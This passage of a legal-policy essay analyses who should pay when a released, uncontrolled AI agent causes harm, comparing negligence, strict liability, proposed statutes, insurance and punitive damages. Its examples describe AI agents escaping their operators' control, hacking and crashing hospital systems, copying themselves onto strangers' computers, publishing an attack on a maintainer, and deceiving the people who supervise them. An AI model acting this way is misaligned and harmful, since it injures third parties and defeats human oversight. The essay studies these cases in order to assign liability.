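The formula works against releasers because keeping a copy of a password takes almost no effort. Some releasers would reply that they wanted to give up control, like the builders who told Hu and colleagues that they wanted agents no censor could stop. A jury would have to count the loss of that benefit as part of the burden of the precaution, but it seems unlikely to outweigh a serious danger to hospital patients.

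Causation can be harder to prove than carelessness, because the victim must show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the harm. If the agent crashed the hospital's computers in four seconds at three in the morning, the releaser could not have stopped it in time even with a shutdown password. The patient would have a stronger case by arguing that launching the agent at all was careless, since the crash would not have happened without the launch.

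Gabriel Weil doubts that negligence law can do this with advanced AI. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that courts look for a missing precaution and do not consider whether an activity should have taken place at all if it was conducted carefully. Ramakrishnan replies by citing cases in which courts did consider that question. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 House of Lords case, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan is more convincing, at least about releasers, because they can hardly claim to have acted carefully.

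Courts also require less proof of causation when carelessness is clear. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back to search for a sailor who had gone overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. There was no proof that a search would have saved the sailor, but the appeal court made the defendant pay full damages.

A releaser might also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) takes this problem seriously, because an agent may pursue its goal in a way that neither its user nor its developer expected. In February 2026, for example, a coding agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had given it broad freedom and had not read the post before it appeared. One answer is to require only that some kind of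 misbehavior was foreseeable. That seems right for someone who released an agent expecting it to break into something, even if they did not expect it to target a hospital.

California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously, but the victim still has to prove the rest of the claim. Yao would divide responsibility between user and developer by using the agent's logs to find where it departed from what the user had authorized. This method would work badly when the releaser kept no logs and authorized the agent to earn money by any means.

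### Liability without carelessness

Even if a company pays for the $50,000 of monitoring, a 0.5% chance of a $10 million harm remains, which is an expected loss of $50,000. Negligence law leaves that loss with the victims because the company was careful, whereas strict liability makes the company bear it.

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* illustrates strict liability with dynamite blasting and a neighbor's pet tiger. If the tiger bites off your hand, the neighbor owes you compensation even if the cage was good. The *Restatements*, influential summaries of American case law, set out when an activity is abnormally dangerous. Under the most recent version, an activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. An older version lists six factors, which also include the activity's value to the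 community and whether it suits its location.

Releasing an uncontrolled agent meets some of these conditions well. It is uncommon, and care cannot make it safe, because the obvious precaution is to keep control of the agent, and then it is no longer a release. But a judge might describe the activity more broadly as "running an AI agent", which is common and which people can do fairly safely. The requirement of physical harm is a more serious obstacle. An agent that only steals money creates no risk of physical harm, and the 1 in 6,700 chance that an agent seriously injures somebody, from the previous section's example, may not be "highly significant".

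The doctrine fits developers less well. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to apply it to people who sell or distribute dangerous things rather than use them. A gun shop, for instance, is not strictly liable for a shooting. A company that publishes an open-weight model resembles the shop, while whoever releases an agent uses the model and creates the danger directly.

### Four proposals

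Weil has campaigned for a broader rule since at least 2024, when AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) described a proposal to change tort law so that people could sue AI companies over near-catastrophic disasters. Besides involving punitive damages, which the next section discusses, the proposal would have the law treat the development of the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Weil argues that some failures come from behavior that "current science cannot predict or prevent", so victims will not be able to point to a precaution the company failed to take. Making the company pay for such failures anyway gives it a reason to consider whether to build the system at all.

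Weil's rule would apply to developers, including the company behind an open-weight model if the model were advanced enough, but it would not change the liability of a person who downloads the model. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, so states could adopt a rule like this unless Congress stopped them. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argued against a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation partly because it could stop states from doing so.

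Eight days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School proposed a liability rule that would cover those who release AI agents. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI creates a risk to computer systems that nobody can fully remove, so courts could treat it as ultrahazardous, as they do blasting and nuclear waste. A hosting provider and a model's user might then be jointly and severally liable for the harm, so the victim could collect the full amount from either.

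This would help the patient if the releaser had vanished but the company renting out the servers could still be found. However, the host might not have known what its customer was running. If one rented server in 100,000 holds an agent that goes on to do $2 million of damage, the host's expected cost is $20 per server. It could add that to every customer's bill or check more carefully who its customers are. The rule would not help against someone who runs the agent on a computer at home, where the host and the user are the same person. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine traditionally concerns physical harm, not financial loss or stolen data, though he thinks courts might extend it to cover them.

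In *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, Soyer and Tettenborn stay closer to traditional liability rules. They propose strict liability when AI causes injury or death, but would require proof of fault when it harms someone's dignity or reputation. The injured patient would therefore not have to prove fault, but the maintainer whom the coding agent attacked would.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, declares the development, training and release of the most powerful AI models abnormally dangerous, which settles by statute what courts might refuse to accept. It applies when a model causes any of the following:

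- at least 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

Only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run are liable. If several such developers contributed to a model, each is liable for the full amount and can then seek a share from the others. A developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that any copy or modified version causes within five years.

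The bill exempts hosts, users and people who build agents from other companies' models, so the person with the rented servers would owe nothing under it, even after a catastrophe. Stripping the guardrails off a model would not change this, because a few hours of extra training use far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The releaser would still be liable under other laws, which the bill preserves. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defends the focus on developers by arguing that victims cannot prove carelessness when only a few laboratories have the evidence. That is a good argument about a model's design, but a releaser's carelessness is usually much easier to see.

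The thresholds also exclude most of the harm a single agent would do. An agent that stole $20,000 from each firm would have to rob more than 50,000 firms to pass $1 billion, and a court might not count stolen money as property damage.

### Tigers and their keepers

The law on dangerous animals offers a model for holding the releaser liable. In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* makes the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species liable for any damage it does, with a few exceptions. A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults, unless restrained, are likely to cause either severe damage or damage that would be severe if it happened. For other animals, the keeper is liable only if further conditions are met, including that the keeper knew about the characteristic that made the animal dangerous.

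A legislature could sort AI agents in the same way. It might list models known to break into computers when left unsupervised, and make anyone who runs one as an agent strictly liable. The operator of any other agent would be strictly liable only after learning that the agent had a harmful tendency, such as opening accounts in other people's names.

The Act's rule on abandoned animals is even more useful, because people who lose or give up an animal remain its keepers until somebody else becomes one. Someone who opens a tiger's cage and drives away is still liable for harm the tiger does a week later. A similar rule for AI agents would cover someone who released an agent and threw away the passwords, unlike Diamantis's test, which depends on control.

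The analogy has a weakness because anyone who possesses the animal can become its keeper. If an agent copies itself onto a stranger's computer, the stranger arguably possesses the copy, which would make the victim liable instead of the releaser. A hosting company might become a keeper in the same way. A statute for AI agents would have to provide that only someone who knowingly takes over an agent replaces its earlier keeper, and that whoever launched the original is also the keeper of its copies.

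| Rule | Developer of an open-weight model | Host | Releaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | If publishing the model was careless and the harm foreseeable | If it ignored clear warnings | Almost always for physical harm, less often for financial loss |
| Weil | Yes, if the model is advanced enough | No | No |
| Porcaro | Only if it also hosts or uses the model | Yes | Yes |
| ARCH Act | Yes, for catastrophes within five years | No | No |
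| Animals Act model | No | Only if it knowingly takes over the agent | Yes |

### The case against strict liability

Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence should remain the main rule for AI developers. Under a general rule of strict liability, a developer would have to pay if a beginner learned enough programming from its model to empty a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, or if a criminal used a model that makes sending emails much faster to distribute malware. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually no court would accept this. General-purpose models also have so many possible uses that their developers would struggle to foresee the misuses or insure against them.

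Defenders of strict liability can answer by limiting it to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen, and excluding ordinary ones, such as sending email. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. Attacking a power grid autonomously, finding flaws in complicated code, and finding flaws only in simple code are abilities that differ mainly in expected harm. To choose a cutoff, a court would have to weigh risks against benefits, as courts already do under negligence law.

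The ARCH Act avoids much of this difficulty by focusing mainly on the size of the harm. A covered model must be capable of causing a catastrophe, but that will rarely be in doubt when one has just happened. The harms in the programming tutor and stolen wallet cases would be far below the Act's thresholds.

Ramakrishnan's objection about socially valuable activity is harder to answer. AI companies receive only part of the benefit their models create, while strict liability would charge them for all of the harm. Suppose publishing a model would bring society $100 million in benefits, of which the developer would receive $10 million. Suppose also that $20 million of expected harm would remain even after every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $10 million by publishing, so it would withhold the model, and society would lose a net gain of $80 million. Under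 negligence law, the developer would take the precautions and publish.

Weil would solve this by subsidizing the kinds of AI development that benefit other people. A grant of $15 million would be enough to make publication worthwhile in this example. But Ramakrishnan points out that a subsidy for the whole company doesn't change its decisions about particular answers. When a user asks about safe doses of a common medicine, the company gains almost nothing by answering and risks a lawsuit if the user takes an overdose. It would have a reason to make the model refuse, however large its grant. Only a subsidy for particular answers would fix that, and it is hard to imagine an agency administering one.

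One could also reply that an activity should stop if it cannot pay for the damage it does, as an English judge said of dangerous machines in 1880. Ramakrishnan answers that liability has probably driven vaccines off the market, or reduced their production, even though they do far more good than harm. Models with strong hacking skills could raise the same problem if defenders used them more effectively than attackers did. The ARCH Act is open to this objection despite its high thresholds, because it holds a developer liable for a catastrophe without taking into account the attacks the same model prevented.

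Ramakrishnan also worries that any kind of tort liability discourages a company from studying its product's dangers, because the results may later help a victim prove what caused the harm or show that the company knew of the risk. Strict liability makes evidence about causation even more damaging to the company, since a victim who proves causation does not also have to prove carelessness.

The choice between publishing a model's weights and keeping them on the developer's servers shows how this could go wrong. If a criminal used the model for an attack, the server logs might provide evidence of it. Downloaded copies send no logs back, so a company that published the weights would be harder to connect to the attack, even though publication made misuse more likely. Under negligence law, the company would also have to consider that a jury might think publication careless. Strict liability removes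 that consideration, so publishing may cost the company less despite the greater risk.

Supporters of strict liability can reply that it removes one reason for secrecy. Liability would not depend on carelessness, so an internal memo warning of danger would do less damage in court. They can also argue that a company that must pay for unexpected failures has a good reason to look for them before release. Ramakrishnan accepts the first point only in part, because such a memo could still lead to punitive damages. The second point seems at least as strong as his objection when a disaster would be easy to trace to one company, but much weaker otherwise. Both sides reason from incentives and from experience with products such as toxic chemicals, and neither has much evidence about AI companies. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law is not enough and that regulators should check companies' safety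 work in advance.

These objections are much weaker against strict liability for releasers. A releaser doesn't supply a useful tool to millions of strangers, and an agent can translate documents just as well when somebody can switch it off. Few releasers run safety research that a lawsuit might discourage.

### How much strict liability adds

The case for strict liability is also weaker for releasers, because they are already easy to blame. *Just Strict Liability* reports that judges and scholars have long explained strict liability as a backup for activities that are reasonable but extraordinarily dangerous, though the article criticizes that explanation. Knowingly releasing an uncontrolled agent is seldom reasonable, and any releaser whom a jury would find reckless has also been negligent.

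The difference is easiest to see in money. Suppose that the patient's injuries are worth $300,000 and that everything except carelessness is already proved. Against the releaser, deleted passwords and chat messages might give the patient a 95% chance of proving carelessness. Strict liability would raise that to 100%, which is worth

0.05 × $300,000 = $15,000

to the patient. Against the developer of the open-weight model, the chance of proving carelessness might be only 20%, because the evidence consists of thousands of design decisions inside the company. There, strict liability would be worth

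0.80 × $300,000 = $240,000

or sixteen times as much. It could also decide whether the patient sues the developer at all. If experts on AI safety would cost $100,000, a 20% chance of $300,000 isn't worth pursuing.

Strict liability therefore matters mainly because it makes claims cheaper to prove and reaches companies that contributed to the harm but are hard to blame, which are also more likely to be able to pay. It would help against the releaser in a few unusual cases, such as when an experimenter had tested the agent for months and had sensible reasons to think it harmless. It would not help the patient find an anonymous releaser, and it would help the firm that lost $300,000 only if the legislature extended it to financial loss.

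### When the releaser's choice protects the developer

A developer sued over an open-weight model will point out that the person who released the agent did so deliberately. American courts have traditionally treated a stranger's deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation, unless the danger of such a crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers hold driving licenses. But Ramakrishnan notes that courts often allow claims against people who had something dangerous stolen from them, at least when the harm was highly foreseeable and especially severe.

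Whether the developer is also liable depends largely on what it knew and how much the releaser changed. Suppose a developer publishes a model that behaved well in tests, and the releaser removes its guardrails, writes software that lets it act as an agent, and throws away the passwords. A court would probably not hold the developer liable. But suppose the developer's own tests had shown that the model hacks other computers when left alone, and the developer had published it with a program for running it unattended. The releaser would then have done roughly what the developer should have expected, so the releaser's choice would be a weak defense for the developer, and the patient could sue both.

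Whether a developer was careless is harder to judge when the releaser removed the model's guardrails. The removal was the releaser's deliberate act, which helps the developer's defense. But developers know that people can remove guardrails within hours, so the removal is foreseeable. A developer that relied on guardrails alone to contain a very dangerous model might therefore be careless even if they worked perfectly when the model was published.

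Foreseeable misuse is not enough to make the developer liable for negligence, because publishing a model also has benefits. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model's safety, and defenders can use it to find flaws in their own systems. A jury could decide that publishing was reasonable even though somebody was bound to misuse the model. Some in the industry think developers should never be liable for misuse of a general-purpose model, a position Ramakrishnan calls "indefensible".

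The ARCH Act would largely replace this inquiry after a catastrophe. The developer could not defend itself by showing that publication was reasonable, and it could rely on the releaser's deliberate act only if the resulting harm was not reasonably foreseeable. The five-year limit could produce odd results. If someone released an agent built on a model that was four years and eleven months old, the developer would be strictly liable for a catastrophe the following week but not for one two months later.

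### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm that their defective products cause, even if they were not at fault. This form of strict liability covers AI developers, because the directive treats software as a product however it is supplied, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to the text published by Lexaris. The victim still has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect.

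EU countries had until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date (Cleary Gottlieb, *EU Product Liability Reform*). An open-weight model published in November 2026 would therefore stay under the old rules even if someone used it to release an agent in 2028. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having put the directive into national law, and twelve other countries as having draft laws. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. Victims in a country that misses the deadline will mostly have to rely on its old law, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies.

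The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exclusion is meant to avoid hampering innovation and research, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. A volunteer who publishes a program for running agents is therefore safe from these claims. A company that publishes an open-weight model may still face them if its license restricts what users can do, because the model then isn't free software in the directive's sense, or if publishing the model is part of its business. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024).

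According to heise online's *EU directive*, manufacturers can be liable for faults that appear later, for as long as they control the product by supplying updates. The developer of an open-weight model cannot update copies that other people have downloaded, so it may escape this continuing liability because it gave up control.

The releaser is not a manufacturer under the directive, because running an agent on rented servers doesn't put a product on the market. A victim would have to sue the developer and show that the model was defective. If it was, the releaser's part in the harm would not reduce what the developer owes. According to Inside Privacy, the directive covers more kinds of damage than the old rules did, including psychological harm. But it protects only individuals, so the patient might have a claim, while the hospital and the small firm would not.

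The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have been more useful against releasers, but it never became law. It would have covered people who used AI systems as well as the companies that supplied them. Once a victim had shown that a defendant was at fault, courts could have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did. The presumption was narrower for private individuals, but it included those who had materially interfered with how the system operated. A court might well have applied it to somebody who made an agent impossible to stop.

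The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. After the break-ins of 2026, some members of the European Parliament asked for it to be revived. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed one of them, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in an October debate the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger and called for a liability law that covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the center-right, replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. His proposal and van Sparrentak's are both aimed at AI companies, not at people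 who download a model and let it run uncontrolled.

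## When the person responsible cannot pay

The liability rules in the previous section do little good if the person who loses the lawsuit cannot pay. Suppose an agent does $10 million of harm and the person who released it owns $100,000. Even if the victims win every claim, they will recover at most one cent for each dollar they lost. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. People who could never pay for a disaster also have less reason to prevent one.

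### The smaller of the harm and the assets

The economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how this affects precautions. People who own less than the harm they might cause treat a huge judgment as if it were a judgment for everything they own. Let h be the harm, y the person's assets, x the cost of taking care, and p(x) the chance of an accident given that much care. A person who must pay for any accident will try to minimize

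x + p(x) × min(y, h)

where min(y, h) means the smaller of the two amounts. Society would want the person to minimize x + p(x) × h instead.

The previous section's negligence example shows the difference. Spending $50,000 on monitoring cut the chance of a $10 million harm from 2% to 0.5%, which saved $150,000 in expected harm. For a releaser who owns $100,000, the saving in expected liability is only

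(0.02 − 0.005) × $100,000 = $1,500

so the releaser won't pay for the monitoring. It would become worth buying only for someone with about $3.3 million at stake, since 1.5% of $3.3 million is roughly $50,000.

These figures are for strict liability. Under negligence law, careful people owe nothing, so the monitoring removes the whole 2% risk of liability and is worth buying for anyone with more than $2.5 million at stake. Shavell therefore considers the problem less severe under negligence.

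| Assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Worth spending $50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,500 | $2,000 | No |
| $1 million | $15,000 | $20,000 | No |
| $3 million | $45,000 | $60,000 | Only under negligence |
| $10 million | $150,000 | $200,000 | Yes |

Someone who releases an uncontrolled agent has already decided not to supervise it, so discouraging the release itself matters more than encouraging supervision. Negligence is no better than strict liability at discouraging release, because a person who releases nothing owes nothing under either rule. Suppose a release is worth $20,000 to a person who can pay at most $100,000 in damages, and it creates a 2% chance of a $10 million harm. The expected harm is $200,000, ten times the benefit. But the person's expected liability is only $2,000, and it falls to $200 if the victims have a 10% chance of finding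 out who released the agent.

Even the $100,000 may be impossible to collect. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that people can sometimes shield their assets from liability. In the United States, bankruptcy can also cancel the debt from a judgment unless the debtor caused a "willful and malicious" injury. In *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a reckless injury doesn't meet that test, so someone who recklessly releases an agent could often escape the debt.

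### Compulsory insurance

Someone in this position has little reason to buy liability insurance. A fair premium for $10 million of coverage against a 2% risk is $200,000, and 99% of that would cover damages the person could never have paid. A legislature can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the person then pays for the expected harm in advance, through premiums.

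An insurer that can check for monitoring will charge less to people who have it. In the example, monitoring reduces the fair premium from $200,000 to $50,000, which easily justifies its cost. But the premium and the monitoring together would cost everything the person owns, and that would deter most people. If the insurer can't check, compulsory insurance may make matters worse, because a fully insured person loses nothing by being careless.

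Insurers can't check how carefully someone manages an agent that nobody controls, so most would probably refuse to cover one. Compulsory insurance would then amount to a ban on releasing such agents. Shavell warns that insurance requirements can exclude people who can't afford the premium, even when their activity does more good than harm. That could be a serious problem for a small company with a useful agent, but it matters much less for uncontrolled releases because their benefits seldom exceed the expected harm.

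The state would have to enforce the insurance requirement. Police can look up a driver's insurance from the car's license plate, but agents have no equivalent, so the state would need hosting companies and developers to demand proof of insurance before letting an agent run. Someone determined to release an agent could avoid these checks by running an open-weight model at home or renting a server in a country with no such rule.

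*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites studies of environmental damage as strong evidence that the judgment-proof problem is real and that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. One of them concerns oil and gas drilling, which happens at fixed sites that an inspector can visit, so it is better evidence about hosting companies than about people running agents at home.

### A deposit before deployment

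A legislature could instead require a bond, which is money that people set aside before starting an agent and lose if it does harm. Shavell studied a similar rule, under which people may engage in a dangerous activity only if they own at least a certain amount. The rule keeps their own money at risk, so it doesn't encourage carelessness as insurance can. But it also excludes people who could pay for the expected harm and not the worst case, so Shavell finds that the best requirement is lower than the full harm.

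*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes a version for agents that trade on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. Each agent would post cryptocurrency as collateral, called a stake, and agents with poor reputations would have to post more. Victims could collect the stake without finding out who had released the agent.

A stake could also deter people who give up control of an agent more than people who keep control. Someone who keeps the keys to the agent's wallet expects to get the stake back, so a $25,000 stake with a 2% chance of forfeiture has an expected cost of $500. Someone who throws the keys away can never reclaim the stake and so loses the full $25,000, which is more than the release is worth to them.

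Marketplaces would enforce the rule by refusing to deal with agents that have no stake, and a program on the blockchain would hold the money. The program can easily confirm that a payment arrived, but it can't verify whether an agent crashed a hospital's computers. Xu treats getting reliable facts about the outside world onto a blockchain as an unsolved research problem. Xu also notes that anyone can create a blockchain identity without approval by generating a pair of cryptographic keys. A releaser can therefore skip the stake, and the agent can still steal from victims who never agreed to deal with it.

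### Charging hosts and developers

If releasers can't pay, the law can make somebody else pay. Shavell argues that extending liability to another party reduces risk to the degree that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A hosting company may have both the assets and the control. In the previous section's example, Porcaro's proposed joint liability cost the host an expected $20 per server. A $5 check on each customer that caught half of the dangerous agents would cut that by $10 per server, so the host would have good reason to do it.

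The developer of an open-weight model often has more money than a host but much less control, because it can't see what people do with downloaded copies. It can decide only whether to publish the model and with what safeguards. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) nevertheless consider liability for developers, because the people who misuse AI may be judgment-proof. They give the example of terrorists, who are unlikely to be deterred by damages because courts can't reach enough of their assets.

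Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, goes further, proposing rules modeled on nuclear power law. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused or easily could have caused a catastrophe. They would have to carry insurance, and nobody else would be liable to the victims. Victims therefore could not sue the releaser, but they would lose little if the releaser owned only $100,000. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, add that under such rules the developer can generally still sue others who were responsible.

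Victims would enforce this kind of liability themselves, and a large company is easy to find. But a determined releaser could leave them with no host to sue by running the agent on a home computer, and no developer to sue by choosing a model from a company that has since closed. A host might also try to avoid liability by moving its riskiest customers to a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell cites research suggesting that companies may reduce their capital when the law makes them liable for what others do.

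### Criminal penalties

A person with no savings can still go to prison. For this reason, Shavell lists criminal liability as a remedy, though he notes that it is costly for society to impose. Fines are less useful because a defendant who is too poor to pay damages may also be unable to pay a fine.

A new criminal law against releasing an uncontrolled agent would also apply before any harm occurred. With the first section's figures and a 10% chance of identification, the expected punishment under such a law is equivalent to losing $30,000, which is 150 times the $200 expected cost of a lawsuit. Without that law, prosecutors would have to wait for a harm that has a 2% chance of happening, and the expected punishment would fall to $600, even if they could then prove the required intent.

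Police and prosecutors would enforce a criminal law against knowingly releasing uncontrolled AI agents. Releasers could avoid prosecution by staying anonymous or by living in a country where the release is legal. A poor releaser who is easy to find would have much more to fear from prosecution than from a lawsuit.

### Punitive damages for near misses

A large enough disaster makes even a rich company judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages it owes. Weil told the AXRP podcast in 2024 that insurance policies usually covered at most about $10 billion, and that after the worst disasters there might be no courts left to hear a claim. Weil proposes that when a smaller accident reveals such a risk, courts should make the company pay for it through punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation.

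Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that recruits people for a risky drug trial through deception and coercion, and hides this from the people supervising it. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is

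0.002 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $2 billion

so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

The punitive damages in this example are 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards well above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy due process. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) also bars juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, a group that would include nearly everyone the catastrophe would hurt. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that the proposal may violate due process and would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages.

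Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples, such as *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. Courts also traditionally require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages. Weil thinks this requirement fits badly with deterrence, and that state courts or legislatures could drop it. That seems right, but a legislature can't remove the constitutional limit.

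Trout also expects courts to estimate catastrophic risk inconsistently, and suspects that companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk relies on such estimates, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how a particular system failed. He told AXRP that juries needn't be accurate as long as they aren't biased in one direction. But their errors don't cancel out when a company can't pay. If one jury awards a tenth of the right amount and another awards ten times the right amount, the first company saves 90% of what it should have paid, while the second may go bankrupt and leave most of the award unpaid.

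Companies might also respond by suppressing the warning signs. The developer in the example could stop its system from faking consent to drug trials without making it any less deceptive in general. That would prevent the small accident, and therefore the lawsuit and punitive damages, but the catastrophic risk would remain. Weil acknowledged this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal. He proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. This removes the reward for a superficial fix, but a company would then pay little for a serious risk if a cheap, superficial fix could have prevented the accident that revealed it. Companies might also hide evidence, as Ramakrishnan fears they would under any tort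 liability, and a possible $2 billion award would give them a much stronger reason to do so.

Weil concedes that the proposal works poorly if small accidents are rare. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, companies should expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause. If only one in ten such deployments led to a small accident, the award in that case would therefore have to be $20 billion. That is about twice the largest insurance policies Weil mentioned, so the company might be judgment-proof again. For companies that don't expect such accidents, Weil would also require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

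Punitive damages would add almost nothing against the person with the rented servers. That person was probably reckless, so courts could award these damages under existing law, but nobody could collect them.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Victims can insure themselves against people who can't pay, as drivers do against uninsured motorists. Shavell notes that New York and New Jersey also had public funds for the victims of such drivers. These arrangements compensate victims but don't discourage anyone from causing harm.

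Trout proposes a government insurance program that would do both. Developers of models above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on the risk of disasters too large for private insurance. The government would estimate that risk by regularly surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, it would pay more for answers that were more common than the respondents had predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

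Trout and Weil both want developers to pay for the expected cost of uninsurable disasters. In the drug trial example, the fee would be about $2 billion whether or not a small accident ever happened, so it would avoid the problem of rare accidents and give developers no reason to hide them. But the experts would have to estimate the risk before anything had gone wrong, while a jury would at least have one failure to examine.

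Weil is more critical of another model for state insurance, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents in the United States. As Trout and colleagues describe it, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Weil objects that this relieves companies of the cost of the worst accidents. He thinks that may be acceptable for nuclear power, because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to do the same for arbitrarily capable AI. Trout's fee partly addresses this objection, because developers would pay in advance for the risk the government takes on. The nuclear program's own fees reflected that risk poorly, since they depended only on a plant's maximum power output.

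Neither program would deter a releaser, who trains no model and so pays no fee. Trout's fee might not discourage developers from publishing open-weight models either. If it depends mainly on the computing power used in training, two developers with equally large models would pay about the same, even if only one let strangers download its model. Trout also admits that governments could not pay damages for the destruction of humanity.

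### What insurers do now

In July 2026, Trout and colleagues found that most insurance against harm by AI agents was unintentional. Older policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and general liability often don't mention AI, so they may cover harm it causes even though the insurer never charged for that risk. Several members of the team work for companies that sell or arrange insurance and so have an interest in a larger market, but insurers' own filings support this part of their account.

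Many insurers are trying to end this accidental coverage. In January 2026, new standard wording took effect that lets American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. The standard definition covers any trained system that can create content, including text and code, so the exclusion applies equally to a chatbot that drafts letters and an agent that moves money. A host whose policy contained this exclusion might have to pay for an agent's damage itself. It would then have more reason to check its customers, but if the host were small, there could be less money for victims.

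A few specialist insurers now sell policies specifically for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. They cover failures such as false statements by a model, leaked data and copyright infringement. A $50 million limit would be enough for the $10 million harm in the example, if an insurer would sell the releaser a policy. But Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask how autonomous a system is, how much human oversight it has and what the plan is if something goes wrong. The releaser would have to answer that nobody oversees the agent and that there is no plan.

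Large disasters are harder to insure because many claims could arrive at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business use, so a single defect could affect thousands of policyholders. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that ordinary policies exclude failures of the underlying model. A mutual insurer owned by the leading AI companies would cover catastrophes instead, with government support for the largest losses. They think policies for businesses using agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

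They also warn that insurers could suddenly stop offering coverage after a disaster. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from many policies, and major construction projects stopped because their loans required coverage that the builders could no longer buy. If the law made insurance compulsory for AI agents, a similar withdrawal would force careful businesses to switch off their agents, while people who had released agents without ever buying insurance could carry on.

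## Requiring agents to carry identification

Someone who releases an uncontrolled agent can be imprisoned, fined or made to pay damages only if they are identified. In the first section's example, raising the chance of identification from 5% to 10% was enough to deter the release. Several legislatures are considering rules that would require agents to carry identification, but someone who plans to release an uncontrolled agent can leave the identification off.

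### How a credential would work

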